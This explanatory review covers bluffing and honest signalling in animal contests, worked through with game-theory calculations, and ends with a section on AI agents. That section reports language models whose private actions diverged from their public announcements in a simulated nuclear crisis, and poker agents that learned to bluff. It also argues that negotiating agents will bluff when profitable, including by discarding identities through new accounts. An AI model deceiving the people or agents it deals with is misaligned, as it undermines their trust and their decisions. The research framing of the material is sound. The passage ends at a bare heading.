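The researchers suggest that a weak male would struggle to bluff because strong displays provoke strong responses. But the males in the experiment displayed freely, and no one tested whether false displays drew more attacks than honest ones. If opponents responded strongly to all strong displays, they would be testing rivals rather than punishing bluffs. It is also unclear what a false colour would misrepresent, since earlier work on the species found that these colours do not predict sprint speed or bite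 force.

### Bluffers that escaped punishment

The black and white crown stripes of white-crowned sparrows affect how birds of different ages and sexes treat each other. Experimenters painted immature females with adult-like crowns and released them into wild and captive flocks. Laubach (2013) reports that dominant adult males in winter flocks do not appear to attack such bluffers more than other birds, which makes successful bluffing potentially "cost-free". Tibbetts and Izzo cite similar experiments on siskins and red-shouldered widowbirds, in which birds with altered badges sometimes rose in status without being challenged.

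Some researchers propose that receivers trust a badge when little is at stake and test it when more is. In brief contests over something of low value, paper wasps respond to a rival's facial markings whether or not they are accurate. They challenge the rival when the contest is longer or the resource is valuable. Using both responses allows badges to be useful and still honest, because badges would prevent no fights if animals tested every rival, and weak animals could bluff freely if they tested none.

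This explanation is plausible, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any result after the fact. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues criticise appeals to context in badge research generally for the same reason. To test the explanation fairly, researchers would need to offer the same animals prizes of different value and predict in advance which bluffers the animals will challenge.

### Why would a receiver bother?

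Attacking a bluffer takes energy and risks injury. If the only benefit were less bluffing across the population, every member would share it, while the attacker alone bore the risk. Animals that left punishment to others would do better, so the behaviour would die out.

Tibbetts and Izzo avoid this problem by arguing that the attacker gains directly, because it may win a higher rank than if it had trusted the false badge. Suppose a wasp gains a net 8 points by beating a weak rival (10 for high rank, minus 2 for the fight) and loses 4 by fighting a strong one. If one strong-faced wasp in ten is a bluffer, fighting all of them loses an average of 2.8 points per fight, so the wasp should submit.

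Now suppose that bluffers always behave weakly in the opening exchanges, while truly strong wasps do so only one time in 20. About 69% of the strong-faced wasps that behave weakly are then bluffers. Fighting one of these wasps earns 4.3 points on average, so an opponent should attack out of self-interest. If the prize were food worth only 1 point, the opponent would lose more by fighting than the food was worth, even if it were certain that its rival was bluffing.

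Webster and colleagues see an advantage in explaining honesty by rivals' aggression rather than by the harm of producing a signal. If growing a badge harmed the animal, natural selection would favour less harmful ways of growing it, and the badge would become easier to fake. Selection does not erode the readiness to challenge rivals in the same way, because a successful challenger gains rank. Webster and colleagues also found very few studies showing that producing a signal harms weak animals more than strong ones. They acknowledge that most research on rivals' aggression has the same gap. Many studies show that animals with strong displays attract aggression, but few measure whether weak animals suffer more from it.

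Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated how self-interested punishment would affect a population. Their 3,000 individuals belonged to three classes of aggressiveness, and 85% signalled dishonestly at the start. The winner of each fight took resources from the loser, and more if the loser's signal was false. The most aggressive individuals, for example, took 75% from an honest loser and everything from a dishonest one.

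False signals eventually disappeared under severe punishment but persisted under somewhat milder punishment, at rates that differed between the classes. The model assumes that a winner can extract more from a dishonest loser, so it does not explain where the reward for punishing comes from. Also, only losers are punished in the model, so a highly aggressive individual that signals weakness usually escapes punishment because it seldom loses to the weaker rivals it attracts.

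## How much bluffing can a signalling system bear?

Some false threats persist when punishment is mild, yet rivals may still benefit from generally retreating when threatened. An animal usually cannot tell whether a particular threat is genuine, so it can only respond in the way that works best on average. That depends on how common bluffs are and on what the animal would win or lose by challenging.

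### When a challenge pays

Suppose that a share *b* of threats are bluffs. An animal that challenges a bluffer wins a prize worth *V*, and one that challenges a genuine fighter loses *D*. An animal that retreats gets nothing. On average, challenging earns:

*b* × *V* − (1 − *b*) × *D*

This is greater than zero only if:

*b* > *D* ÷ (*V* + *D*)

If the prize is worth 1 point and a genuine fighter does 4 points of harm, a challenger gains on average only if more than 80% (4 ÷ 5) of threats are bluffs. At 70%, it would lose half a point on average, so it should retreat even though most threats are false. If the prize is worth 4 points and a genuine fighter does 1 point of harm, the threshold is 20%, and with 30% bluffs a challenger would gain half a point on average.

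A quick, low-risk test of the opponent lowers the threshold. Suppose a brief probe loses the animal 0.2 points in time and risk, exposes any bluff, and lets the animal leave without further harm if the threat is genuine. The average payoff from probing is then *b* × *V* − 0.2, which is positive when *b* is greater than 0.2 ÷ *V*.

| Value of the prize | Harm from a genuine fighter | An outright challenge pays above | A probe pays above |
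|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% bluffs | 20% bluffs |
| 4 | 1 | 20% bluffs | 5% bluffs |

The first touch of claws in a fiddler crab fight and a mantis shrimp's blow to a rival's tail plate are both probes of this kind. Neither is completely safe or completely informative.

If bluffs are rarer than the threshold, animals lose by checking threats, so they check less and bluffing becomes safer. Above the threshold, animals gain by checking, and bluffers do worse. The share of bluffs can therefore settle near the threshold, as the share of Hawks does in the Hawk-Dove game. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a similar balance in courtship, called a hybrid equilibrium. High-quality males always give a signal of quality, and low-quality males sometimes do. A female gets 2 points from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from a low-quality one and 1 from refusing, so she does equally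 well by accepting or refusing when half the signals are false.

A population may not have enough weak animals for bluffs to reach the threshold. Dawkins and Guilford (1991) point out in *The corruption of honest signalling* that the length of the moult limits how many mantis shrimps can bluff. In the earlier illustration, about 8% of residents were soft at any time. Even if they all threatened, bluffs would make up only 29% of threats, because some hard-shelled residents threaten too. If the threshold is higher than that, intruders should never challenge, and all soft residents can bluff.

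### Why the strongest and the weakest threaten

Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons argued in *The cost of threat displays and the stability of deceptive communication* (1995) that widespread bluffing need not destroy a signal. Biologists once reasoned that it would, according to a University of Rochester press release. In the paper's model, each animal knows its own strength but not its opponent's, and threatening makes an animal more vulnerable. The strongest and weakest animals can both threaten while those in between do not.

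A small numerical example reproduces the pattern. Residents are weak, middling or strong, and an intruder is equally likely to be middling or strong. The resident's cavity is worth 10 points to either animal. A fight takes 2 points from each animal, and another 6 from a resident that threatens and then loses the fight. The stronger animal always wins, and when the two are equally strong, the resident wins three times in four.

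Suppose that weak and strong residents threaten, that middling ones do not, and that one threat in ten comes from a weak resident. The intruders should then behave as follows:

- A middling intruder leaves if the resident threatens. By attacking it would gain 8 points from a weak resident but lose 2 to a strong one, so attacking pays only if more than 20% of threats are bluffs.
- A middling intruder attacks a resident that does not threaten. That resident must be middling too, and the intruder gains 0.5 points on average.
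- A strong intruder attacks every resident. It easily beats weak and middling residents, and even against a strong one it gains 0.5 points on average.

Given these responses, each resident does best by behaving as assumed.

| Resident | Average if it threatens | Average if it stays without threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | (10 − 8) ÷ 2 = 1 | −2 |
| Middling | (10 − 8) ÷ 2 = 1 | (5.5 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1.75 |
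| Strong | (10 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7 | (8 + 5.5) ÷ 2 = 6.75 |

A weak resident gains most by threatening because it would lose to any intruder that attacked. Its threat drives off middling intruders, and this benefit outweighs the extra harm from strong ones. It would gain nothing by leaving at once. A middling resident gains less from threatening because it would usually beat the intruders its threat drives away, yet it risks just as much. A strong resident gains least because it would have won those fights anyway, but it seldom loses and so seldom suffers the extra harm.

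Adams compares the result to draw poker, in which a player with a weak hand sometimes does best by raising the stakes. A player with a middling hand has less need to bluff because they may win without bluffing.

Bluffing also has a limit in this example. If one threat in four came from a weak resident, middling intruders would gain half a point on average by challenging. A weak resident that threatened would then lose 8 points every time, and the pattern would break down.

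The vulnerability cost falls most heavily on weak residents, which lose to every strong intruder, whereas strong residents lose to only a quarter of them. American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* gives such a difference as a condition for the handicap principle to work. A gazelle that sees a predator may "stot", or leap high into the air. A weak gazelle that stotted as vigorously as a strong one would waste strength it needed to escape. But weak residents in the example still bluff, because they gain much more from a successful threat than strong ones do. A heavier penalty for weak animals keeps a signal honest only if it outweighs their larger gain.

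Mantis shrimps inspired the model, so their behaviour is not an independent test of it. The comparison between soft and armoured residents also provides little evidence about animals of moderate strength. A better test would be to check whether moderately strong armoured residents threaten less than both weaker and stronger ones.

### Do most signals have to be honest?

Strict versions of the handicap principle left no room for dishonest signals. In *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, Johnstone and Grafen (1993) argued that stable signals need to be honest only "on average". They showed that if signallers use several strategies at equilibrium, costly signals cannot rule out dishonesty entirely.

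Johnstone and Grafen's model is a version of the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after an English poet who is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier. In Maynard Smith's original game, a child can signal that it is in need. Complete honesty in that game requires a fairly costly signal, according to *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*. In Johnstone and Grafen's version, most signallers are honest and a small minority cheat.

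Cheating might persist if some animals lose less by signalling than others do. Suppose that half of 1,000 nestlings are hungry and beg, and that 50 of the 1,000 lose so little by begging that they do it even when full. At any time about 25 of those 50 are full, so the parents hear 525 nestlings begging, of which about 5% don't need food. The parents cannot pick out the cheats, and ignoring all begging would leave the hungry chicks unfed.

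*When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling in the Sir Philip Sidney game?* used genetic algorithms (computer searches that imitate natural selection) and found another solution to Johnstone and Grafen's game. Therefore, a population that could support a few cheats will not necessarily evolve to have them.

In 2000, Számadó proposed a different kind of mixture for rivals whose interests conflict and whose threats take no energy. He began with Enquist's game, in which strong animals show A and honest weak ones show B. In the earlier example, half the animals are strong, the prize is worth 4 points and a fight between equals earns each animal 1 point on average. Bluffing spreads if a weak animal loses only 2 points against a strong one.

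However, the bluffers' advantage shrinks as they become common, because they meet fewer honest weak animals that give way. When half the weak animals bluff, the two kinds do equally well:

- Bluffer: 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- Honest weak animal: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

If more than half of the weak animals bluffed, the honest ones would do better, so the mixture of bluffing and honesty is stable. The stable proportion of bluffers depends on how much a strong opponent hurts a weak one.

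| Harm to a weak animal from a strong one | Weak animals that bluff | Threats that are bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 43% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

In the last row every animal shows A, so rivals can't judge strength from the display. In the three rows above it, an animal that shows A is still more likely than average to be strong, and an honest weak animal should still retreat from it.

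Bluffs can even outnumber genuine threats. If one animal in five is strong and a strong opponent does 8 points of harm, then at equilibrium half the weak animals bluff and two-thirds of threats are false. An honest weak animal should still retreat from a threat. Challenging a bluffer gains it 1 point on average and challenging a strong animal loses it 8, so it would benefit from challenging only if more than 89% of threats were bluffs.

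Whether such threats are honest "on average" depends on what the phrase means. Most are false, but an animal that threatens has a 33% chance of being strong, compared with 20% for the whole population. Dawkins and Guilford had already objected that a signal can be worth heeding on average even when cheating is widespread, and that calling such a system honest would trivialise the word. The receiver's threshold is a clearer standard because it does not depend on how "honest" is defined.

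The two models also explain cheating differently. In Johnstone and Grafen's model, which uses the Sidney game, the signal is costly, signallers can follow different strategies, and the animals partly share an interest. In Számadó's model, the signal is free, the rivals want the same prize, and a bluffer cannot escape a strong opponent unharmed. The mixture of honesty and bluffing can arise because some weak animals always bluff and others never do, or because each weak animal bluffs some of the time. Researchers would have to watch the same individuals in many contests to distinguish these two possibilities.

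### The dispute over stable mixtures

In 2013, Helgesen and colleagues rejected the idea of a stable mixture, claiming that "there remains no working game theoretical model of such a communication system". They objected that Számadó and Szalai had considered only eight strategies and used unusual payoffs.

The dispute over payoffs mainly concerned what happens when two weak animals both flee. In Számadó's earlier model, a bluffer withdraws if its opponent also shows A, so two bluffers that meet both withdraw. Each gets half the prize on average but suffers the same harm as if they had fought. In the example above, they would average 1 point each, compared with 2 without the harm. The harm makes bluffing less profitable as it becomes common, which helps to maintain the mixture. The objection has some force, because it is hard to see why two animals that run away from each other should both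 be hurt.

In his 2017 simulations, Számadó used the payoffs that Helgesen and colleagues preferred and allowed every strategy to evolve. The game has 324 possible strategies, but because each animal was weak or strong for life, there were only 36 distinct ways of behaving. The new payoffs made mixtures of honest and false signals less common but did not eliminate them, although they came close in one set of conditions. To remove nearly all signalling, Számadó had to change the strategies, the payoffs, the starting population and the range of values for prizes and fights.

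These results refute the claim that no such mixture can evolve, but they are weak evidence that mixtures are common in nature. Számadó took most of his 3,000 combinations of prize and fight values from conditions in which signalling had evolved in the earlier study. In the conditions that Helgesen and colleagues chose, signalling seldom evolved, whatever payoffs he used.

Számadó suggests that such mixtures could explain the misleading song sparrows, since some populations in his simulations contained weak animals that signalled strength alongside strong animals that signalled weakness. That exact combination disappeared with the newer payoffs, though a similar one remained. Also, honest and dishonest animals of the same strength should do equally well at a stable mixture, but the misleading sparrows survived longer than the honest ones. The mixture could still be stable if the misleading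 males were less successful in some other way, for example by fathering fewer chicks.

Soft song also signals willingness to attack, while the animals in the simulations differ in strength. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, notes that theorists agree less about whether signals of motivation can be stable than about whether signals of size or strength can. A model in which each animal's strength is fixed for life may not apply well to males whose resolve can change from one contest to the next.

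### Why settle for an unreliable signal?

Dawkins and Guilford argue that an animal often should not insist on a more reliable signal, even when one is available, because finding out the truth also takes the receiver's time and energy and can put it in danger. Red deer stags roar slowly when a contest begins, so a stag that wants to hear how fast his rival can roar has to keep roaring at a high rate himself, and both may end up exhausted. In courtship, a female that watches a long display loses time and may be exposed to predators that the male attracts.

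A receiver should accept a less reliable signal that is easier to assess when the extra information from a full assessment is worth less than the effort of getting it. With the probe described earlier, an animal that finds food worth 0.1 points should never spend 0.2 points on checking whether its rival is bluffing, even if every threat is false. If the food is worth 4 points, the animal should check when more than 5% of threats are bluffs.

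Research on plumage badges offers some support for this argument. Dawkins and Guilford cite Rohwer's finding that birds were more likely to respect badges when food was scattered than when it was clumped. A bird that gives up one scattered seed can probably find another nearby, so it has little reason to test its rival. But clumped food also brings birds closer together, which could cause more fights whether or not they trust badges.

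Animals that meet often can remember the result of an earlier assessment instead of repeating it. Hens fight and display when they first meet, then keep to the resulting pecking order. Remembering earlier results would work less well for rutting stags, which eat little while guarding females and can lose condition quickly. An animal that meets strangers might rely on experience with others that looked similar. For example, a bird that repeatedly loses to dark-badged rivals may learn to avoid all dark-badged birds, which would give a weak bird with a dark badge an advantage.

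Dawkins and Guilford conclude that the amount of cheating a system tolerates depends on what receivers lose and gain by checking. Cheats also need honest signallers, because if none of the animals that threaten were dangerous, receivers could check safely and would stop retreating from threats.

This verbal argument explains why cheating should exist better than it explains how common cheating should be. Dawkins and Guilford expected dishonest signals to be widespread, but the effort receivers need to assess a signal varies. A toad can hear the pitch of a croak without the long exchange that a roaring match requires, and large antlers are easy to see. When an informative signal is easy to assess, receivers have little reason to rely on a less informative one.

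### When every male exaggerates

The models so far divide animals into a few types, but in the model by Dashtbali and colleagues, bodies and signals can be any size. From a distance, a male with body size *B* and a false signal of size *S* looks like a fighter of strength (1 + *S*) × *B*. Once the males touch, his rival judges his real strength, *B*.

Suppose a male has a body size of 1.5 and a signal of 0.5. He looks like a fighter of strength 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, half as strong again as he is. He meets a male with a body size of 2 and no false signal. If the males have no general tendency to escalate or retreat, the rival's chance of seeking contact is:

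1 ÷ (1 + √(2.25 ÷ 2)) = 49%

Without the false signal, the value under the square root would be 1.5 ÷ 2, and the chance would be 54%. The signal makes the rival only slightly less willing to continue because, in this model, males judge each other imprecisely at a distance. If they fought, the smaller male would have a 43% chance of winning. An honest signal of the same size, such as a working weapon, would raise his strength to 2.25 and his chance of winning to 53%.

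A male in this model also counts his own false signal when he decides whether to seek contact, so the smaller male's willingness to do so rises from 46% to 51%. He resembles Maynard Smith and Parker's "optimistic" bluffer, which behaved as though it were as big as it looked. A male that adjusted for his own exaggeration could avoid some of the contests this male enters.

Dashtbali and colleagues found that honest signals evolved to be larger than dishonest ones when both took equal resources to produce, because honest signals help a male win fights as well as deter rivals. False signals in nature may take fewer resources to produce than working weapons, so this finding does not show that the largest display is always the most honest.

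The males' readiness to escalate depended mainly on the value of the prize and the harm from losing, which were the same whether the signals were honest or false. A population with false signals was therefore no more aggressive on average than one with honest signals.

Dangerous fights favoured bluffing only up to a point. As losing became more harmful, males at first avoided contact, more contests ended at a distance, and false signals grew. When losing became very harmful, males that had made contact were unlikely to go on to a full fight. Contact then became a safer way to compare strength, so males sought it more often and false signals shrank. Dashtbali and colleagues predict that animals invest most in false signals where most contests end at the display stage. Biologists could test this by comparing species.

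The model does not show how many bluffers a population can bear, because every male exaggerates. If the rival in the example also had a signal of 0.5, he would seem to have a strength of 3, and his chance of seeking contact would return to 54%, as if neither male had a signal. Signal size varies randomly by up to 10% in either direction, so when the average is 0.5, signals can reverse the apparent order of two males only if their bodies differ by less than about 7%. The males are in the same position as red deer stags that all stretch their throats.

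Receivers' sensitivity to the signal does not evolve in this model either. Dashtbali and colleagues acknowledge that receivers might stop responding if the signal became unreliable enough. They point out, however, that a weak link between signal and strength may be enough when receivers have no better information. Blanchard's cricket frogs, for instance, use the pitch of a rival's call to judge his fighting ability, although the two are only weakly related.

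### Do real populations stay below the threshold?

The receiver's threshold can also be expressed as a minimum level of harm. If a share *b* of threats are bluffs, retreating is better than challenging outright when the harm from a genuine fighter exceeds *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) times the value of the prize. The table applies this to the animals described earlier, treating the share of weak-clawed crabs as if it were the share of bluffs.

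| Animals | Estimated share of bluffs | Retreat pays if losing a fight does more harm than |
|---|---|---|
| *Uca mjoebergi* males near Darwin | 7.4% | 8% of the prize's value |
| *Uca lactea* males seen fighting | 20.9% | 26% |
| Threatening mantis shrimps (illustrative calculation) | 26% | 35% |
| Fiddler crab populations with the most regrown claws | 45% | 82% |

None of these shares is too high for threats to be worth heeding, but this is a weak result because nobody has measured the prize and the harm on the same scale. A burrow protects a crab and helps him to mate, while an injury may reduce his matings for months, so both would have to be converted into expected offspring. If the harm from losing a fight were 5% of the value of a burrow, a male *U. mjoebergi* should challenge once 4.8% of threats are bluffs, and the observed 7.4% would be too high for him to heed them. If the harm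 were 20%, the threshold would be 17%, and he should retreat. Without those measurements, a biologist can explain either response by choosing suitable values.

The proportion of threats that are false can differ from the proportion of animals that are weak. Male crabs with regrown claws often avoid fights with other males, so they may make fewer threats than expected from their share of the population, whereas soft mantis shrimps threaten more than armoured ones. Some crabs with regrown claws also win their fights, which reduces the benefit of challenging and raises the proportion of false threats needed to make a challenge worthwhile.

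A male fiddler crab can touch claws with a rival first and leave if the rival's claw feels strong, so the risk of a full fight may not be the right comparison. If a touch revealed every weak claw, a male *U. mjoebergi* should skip it only if he would lose more than about 7% of the burrow's value by touching. Many crab fights end at the contact stage, so a brief touch may often be worth the risk.

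Mantis shrimps do not become more cautious after a failed bluff. This would be expected if the population is below the threshold, but also if the animals do not adjust to the risk of a bluff. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the size of the cavity while keeping the resident, the intruder's size and the display the same. Intruders that weigh the risk should challenge more often for a cavity they need than for one they could easily replace.

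## What do animal contests predict for populations of AI agents?

Researchers who build artificial contestants can set what a bluffer gains and loses, which nobody has yet measured on a single scale in wild animals. They have done this with simulated animals, robots and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to pursue a goal. Many current agents run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and reason in ordinary language. In several of these experiments, the contestants came to bluff or mislead each other without being programmed to.

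### Simulated fighters with time to escape

In *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems*, Noble (1998) simulated contests to test whether honest threats would evolve from the movements that precede an attack. Each animal moved along a line with attack at one end and escape at the other. It started in the middle and needed at least four steps to reach either end, so its rival could watch it approach. It knew its own fighting ability but not its rival's. The prize was worth 100 points, and an animal under attack lost 5 to 15 points per step, depending on the attacker's strength. More successful animals left more offspring over 5,000 generations, and Noble ran each version ten times.

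Reliable signals of strength did not evolve. When fighting ability varied continuously, seeing a rival's movements reduced all-out fights from 43.5% of contests to 28%. But if weak animals could tell when to give way, the remaining fights should more often have been between well-matched animals, and they were not. The populations also did much worse than those in which each animal could see its rival's strength directly.

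Weak animals sometimes opened as if they were strong. In a typical run, the weakest animals began with the fastest possible advance about 25% of the time, compared with about 42% for the strongest. Noble thinks bluffing carried little risk because weak animals could flee before they were badly hurt. An animal that advanced for one step and then turned back would escape on the sixth step. Even the strongest opponent could attack it for only about three steps and take 45 points from it, whereas a drawn-out fight between two weak animals could take nearly 200 points from each.

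Noble's result therefore matches what Enquist's model predicts when bluffers can escape. A natural follow-up, which Noble did not run, would have the first blow land before a bluffer can turn back.

### Robots that misled each other about food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved control systems for small robots that searched an arena for food. They did this in a detailed simulation and later transferred the results to real robots. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also shine a blue light visible to the others. Only eight of the ten robots in a group could feed at once, so a robot that revealed the food might lose its place.

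The researchers varied whether the robots in a group were identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations per run. When the robots were identical and selection favoured the best groups, useful signals evolved in every run. In 12 runs the robots shone their lights near food, and in the other eight near poison.

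Unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to shine their lights far from the food. Yet in 17 of the 20 runs, robots moved towards blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots had flashed at random, so the light was brightest where they gathered to feed, and moving towards it became a good way to find food. Robots could then draw competitors away by flashing elsewhere. Groups of these robots found less food than groups whose lights the researchers had switched off.

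Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tracked this process in more detail in unrelated robots. The light revealed most about the food's location at generation 16. The robots then began to keep their lights off near food, but the light always carried some information. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never shone their lights near food, while 11.2% shone them there more than half the time.

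Mitri and colleagues explain that some information survived because robots followed the light less as it became less informative. A robot that lit up beside food then attracted fewer competitors, so selection for hiding the food weakened before the information disappeared. The same may happen with threats, since there is less to gain from faking a signal that few receivers heed. However, the robots' lights concerned food, and no robot threatened another, so these experiments show how misleading signals evolve but not that robots bluff about strength or resolve.

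### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model publicly announced an action and privately chose one, from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two did not have to match, so Payne could count how often a model's action differed from its announcement.

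They matched about 70% of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini on 50%. Payne gives a fuller breakdown for Claude:

| Level of escalation | Did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

An agent bluffs about its resolve only when it does less than it announced. When Claude's actions didn't match its words, it had mostly done more than it announced, like the aggressive song sparrows that sing few soft songs before they attack. Payne reasonably counts both kinds of mismatch as deception, so the 30% of turns on which words and acts diverged is not a rate of bluffing.

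The table may also hide some bluffs. Payne appears to sort the turns by what Claude did, so if Claude announced a nuclear strike and then did very little, the turn would fall in the "low" row. Sorting the turns by what Claude announced would measure bluffing better, because it would show how often Claude carried out its most serious threats.

One game shows how a reputation for bluffing can mislead an opponent. GPT-5.2 announced a sharp escalation against Gemini but took only conventional action. On the next turn it announced a large nuclear campaign. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through, so it predicted a conventional mobilisation. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 chose the campaign it had announced, and one of the game's random accidents then turned it into all-out war. But according to some of his footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself.

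Threats rarely worked in these games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. Both sides chose their announcements and actions at the same time, so a threat could influence an opponent only on later turns, after the opponent had seen whether the sender carried it out. A bluffer gains only if its rival gives way before discovering the bluff, so the models had little to gain from bluffing.

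The models may also have been acting in character, since their instructions described the leaders' temperaments and one leader was supposed to be unpredictable. Each pair of different models played each other only six times, in varied scenarios. The games show that language models sometimes announce one thing and do another, but not reliably how often a commercial agent would do so.

### Bluffing at cards

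Poker resembles an animal contest more closely because players cannot see each other's strength and a bet can make a rival leave. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and a player bets another 10. An opponent whose hand can beat only a bluff risks 10 chips to win 20 by calling, so by the receiver's threshold it should call if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. A player that bluffs less often than this could safely bluff more.

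*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) describes two agents that learned to bluff in a simplified form of poker without being taught to. One learned from experience which actions were rewarded, while the other calculated a strategy that no opponent could exploit. Their bluffs succeeded at about the same rate. The first agent bluffed more with weak hands, as Adams's comparison between poker and mantis shrimps would suggest. The second preferred to bluff with hands of middling strength, which fits the comparison less well.

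Language models have been less skilful. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, played Liar's Poker, in which players make increasingly high claims about the digits they hold between them. Both models calculated the probabilities, always bid according to the result, and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that models up to o4-mini lost to a program designed to give opponents nothing to exploit, although some of the larger models did well against weaker programs.

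*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) suggests why a language model can give a sensible reason for one bet and still bluff too often or too rarely overall. Most writing about poker discusses how to play a particular hand, but good bluffing depends on how often a player bets across all the hands they might hold.

*Poker Arena* (2026) counts a bluff whenever a model bets or raises in the later rounds with less than a 35% chance of winning. In its worked example, the model Grok bluffed on six of its bets and raises (5.5%), and four of the bluffs succeeded. A second language model classified all six as intentional, based on Grok's reasoning. If Grok always bluffed that rarely, an opponent whose hand could beat only a bluff should fold to any bet larger than about 6% of the pot. Grok could then have gained by bluffing more, though six bluffs are too few to establish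 its usual rate.

### When should agents bluff?

The animal research suggests some conditions under which we should expect AI agents to bluff. The predictions below are inferences, and none of the experiments described earlier tested them directly.

Suppose a buyer's agent asks a seller's agent for a $10 discount, claiming to have a better offer elsewhere. The seller would still make $40 after the discount, but would lose all of it if the buyer left. If the seller can't check the claim, it should refuse only if more than 80% of such claims are false. If it can check the rival offer for $1 without losing the sale, it should check when more than 10% are false. If an automatic check costs 10 cents, the threshold falls to 1%. Bluffing should therefore be more common where agents cannot see each other's alternatives and checking is slow or expensive.

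The penalty for a caught bluffer matters just as much. Suppose sellers check one claim in five and grant the discount otherwise. A bluffing buyer with no other offer then gets the $10 discount four times in five, or $8 on average. The table shows the buyer's net gain under different penalties.

| If the seller catches the bluff | Average gain from bluffing |
|---|---|
| The buyer pays the normal price | $8 |
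| It also loses $60 because others stop believing it | $8 − $12 = −$4 |
| It escapes that loss by opening a new account for $5 | $8 − $1 = $7 |
| It forfeits a $50 deposit | $8 − $10 = −$2 |

An agent in the first row is in a similar position to a newly moulted mantis shrimp that would lose its cavity if it didn't bluff. In the second row, other agents remember the bluff, much as mandrills remember each other's past behaviour. But software can discard its identity more easily than most animals can. If new accounts are cheap, bluffing should spread even among agents with excellent memories, unless they distrust newcomers or demand a deposit. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same bargaining task and changing only the price of a new account.

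A claim about resolve is harder to check than a claim about a rival offer. An agent can write "this is my final offer" whether or not it means to walk away, so the phrase is a conventional signal. It takes even less commitment than a sparrow's soft song, because the agent doesn't have to come within a rival's reach. Between anonymous agents that can back down without penalty, such claims should become nearly worthless, as the theorists of the 1970s expected of animal threats.

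### Does training work like natural selection?

Training could favour either honesty or bluffing in AI agents because developers can choose what to reward, whereas natural selection favours whatever increases an animal's own reproductive success. An agent trained only to maximise its own profit should learn to bluff when bluffing is profitable, as the poker programs did, but one trained to avoid false statements may stay honest even when honesty loses it money.

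Payne suspects that training on human approval made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate in games without a deadline. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline but six of its eight games with one, in which it escalated much further. He could not test this explanation because he had no access to the model's training. If he is right, a model may abandon under pressure a tendency it learned in training, so an agent that is honest in ordinary negotiations might bluff when it is about to lose.

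How quickly each side adapts also matters. In a separate simulation of food and alarm calls, Noble made receivers' responses evolve more slowly than signals by cutting the responses' mutation rates to a tenth. Signallers then sometimes obtained responses that harmed the receivers, though he could not fully explain why. Something similar could happen if a company changed its agent's bargaining instructions every day but the other agents learned nothing until their next round of training, a delay that would favour bluffing. Agents that learn from their records of past deals would catch up sooner.

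An experiment like that of Floreano and colleagues could separate these effects. Researchers could train some copies of one model on individual profit, some on both parties' joint profit and some with a penalty for false threats. They could then compare how often each version bluffs, including when it faces a deadline or a large loss.

### When rivals are copies of the same model

Two robots with identical control systems had little to gain by misleading each other, because a design that harmed its own copies was less likely to survive. Floreano and colleagues found that the ability to signal helped identical robots even when selection acted on individuals. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports the same tendency in a selection experiment on bacteria, where signalling partly broke down as relatedness fell.

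Copies of a language model may not have this reason to be honest. If one copy works for a buyer and another for a seller, they share a policy, but neither gains from the other's profit. Payne's three games between copies of the same model turned out very differently. Claude against Claude ended after seven turns, with nuclear weapons used by the fourth, whereas GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. With one game for each model, these results show only that copies do not always settle their disputes peacefully.

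A shared policy could also discourage bluffing because an agent that catches one copy in a bluff learns something about all the others. A bluffer could not escape its reputation by opening a new account if rivals could tell which model was behind it. To separate the effects of shared policy and shared interest, researchers could pair agents with either a copy or a different model, and have them keep their own profits in some trials and pool them in others. If shared interest is what reduces bluffing, pooling profits should reduce it in both kinds of pair, and playing against a copy should make little difference.

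### Agents that reason about the game

A mantis shrimp does not have to understand why its threat works, but a language model can read the rules of a new game and work out in its first contest that bluffing would be to its advantage. The same ability could help its opponent see through the bluff. Reasoning may therefore help both sides adapt faster without favouring either. The poker results also suggest that models do not always find the best rate of bluffing by reasoning.

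Researchers could test whether an agent responds to incentives by changing the penalty for a failed threat and keeping the rest of the task the same. If it does, it should bluff less as the penalty rises. They could also compare what the agent tells its opponent with what it writes in private. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) sets out rules for classifying private notes. A note counts as a threat only if the agent itself plans to use a bad outcome as leverage. Sounding aggressive, raising its own bid or predicting that talks will fail is not enough. An agent that threatened to leave but privately planned to accept would be bluffing, provided the note reflected what it was going to do.

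### Opening up the software

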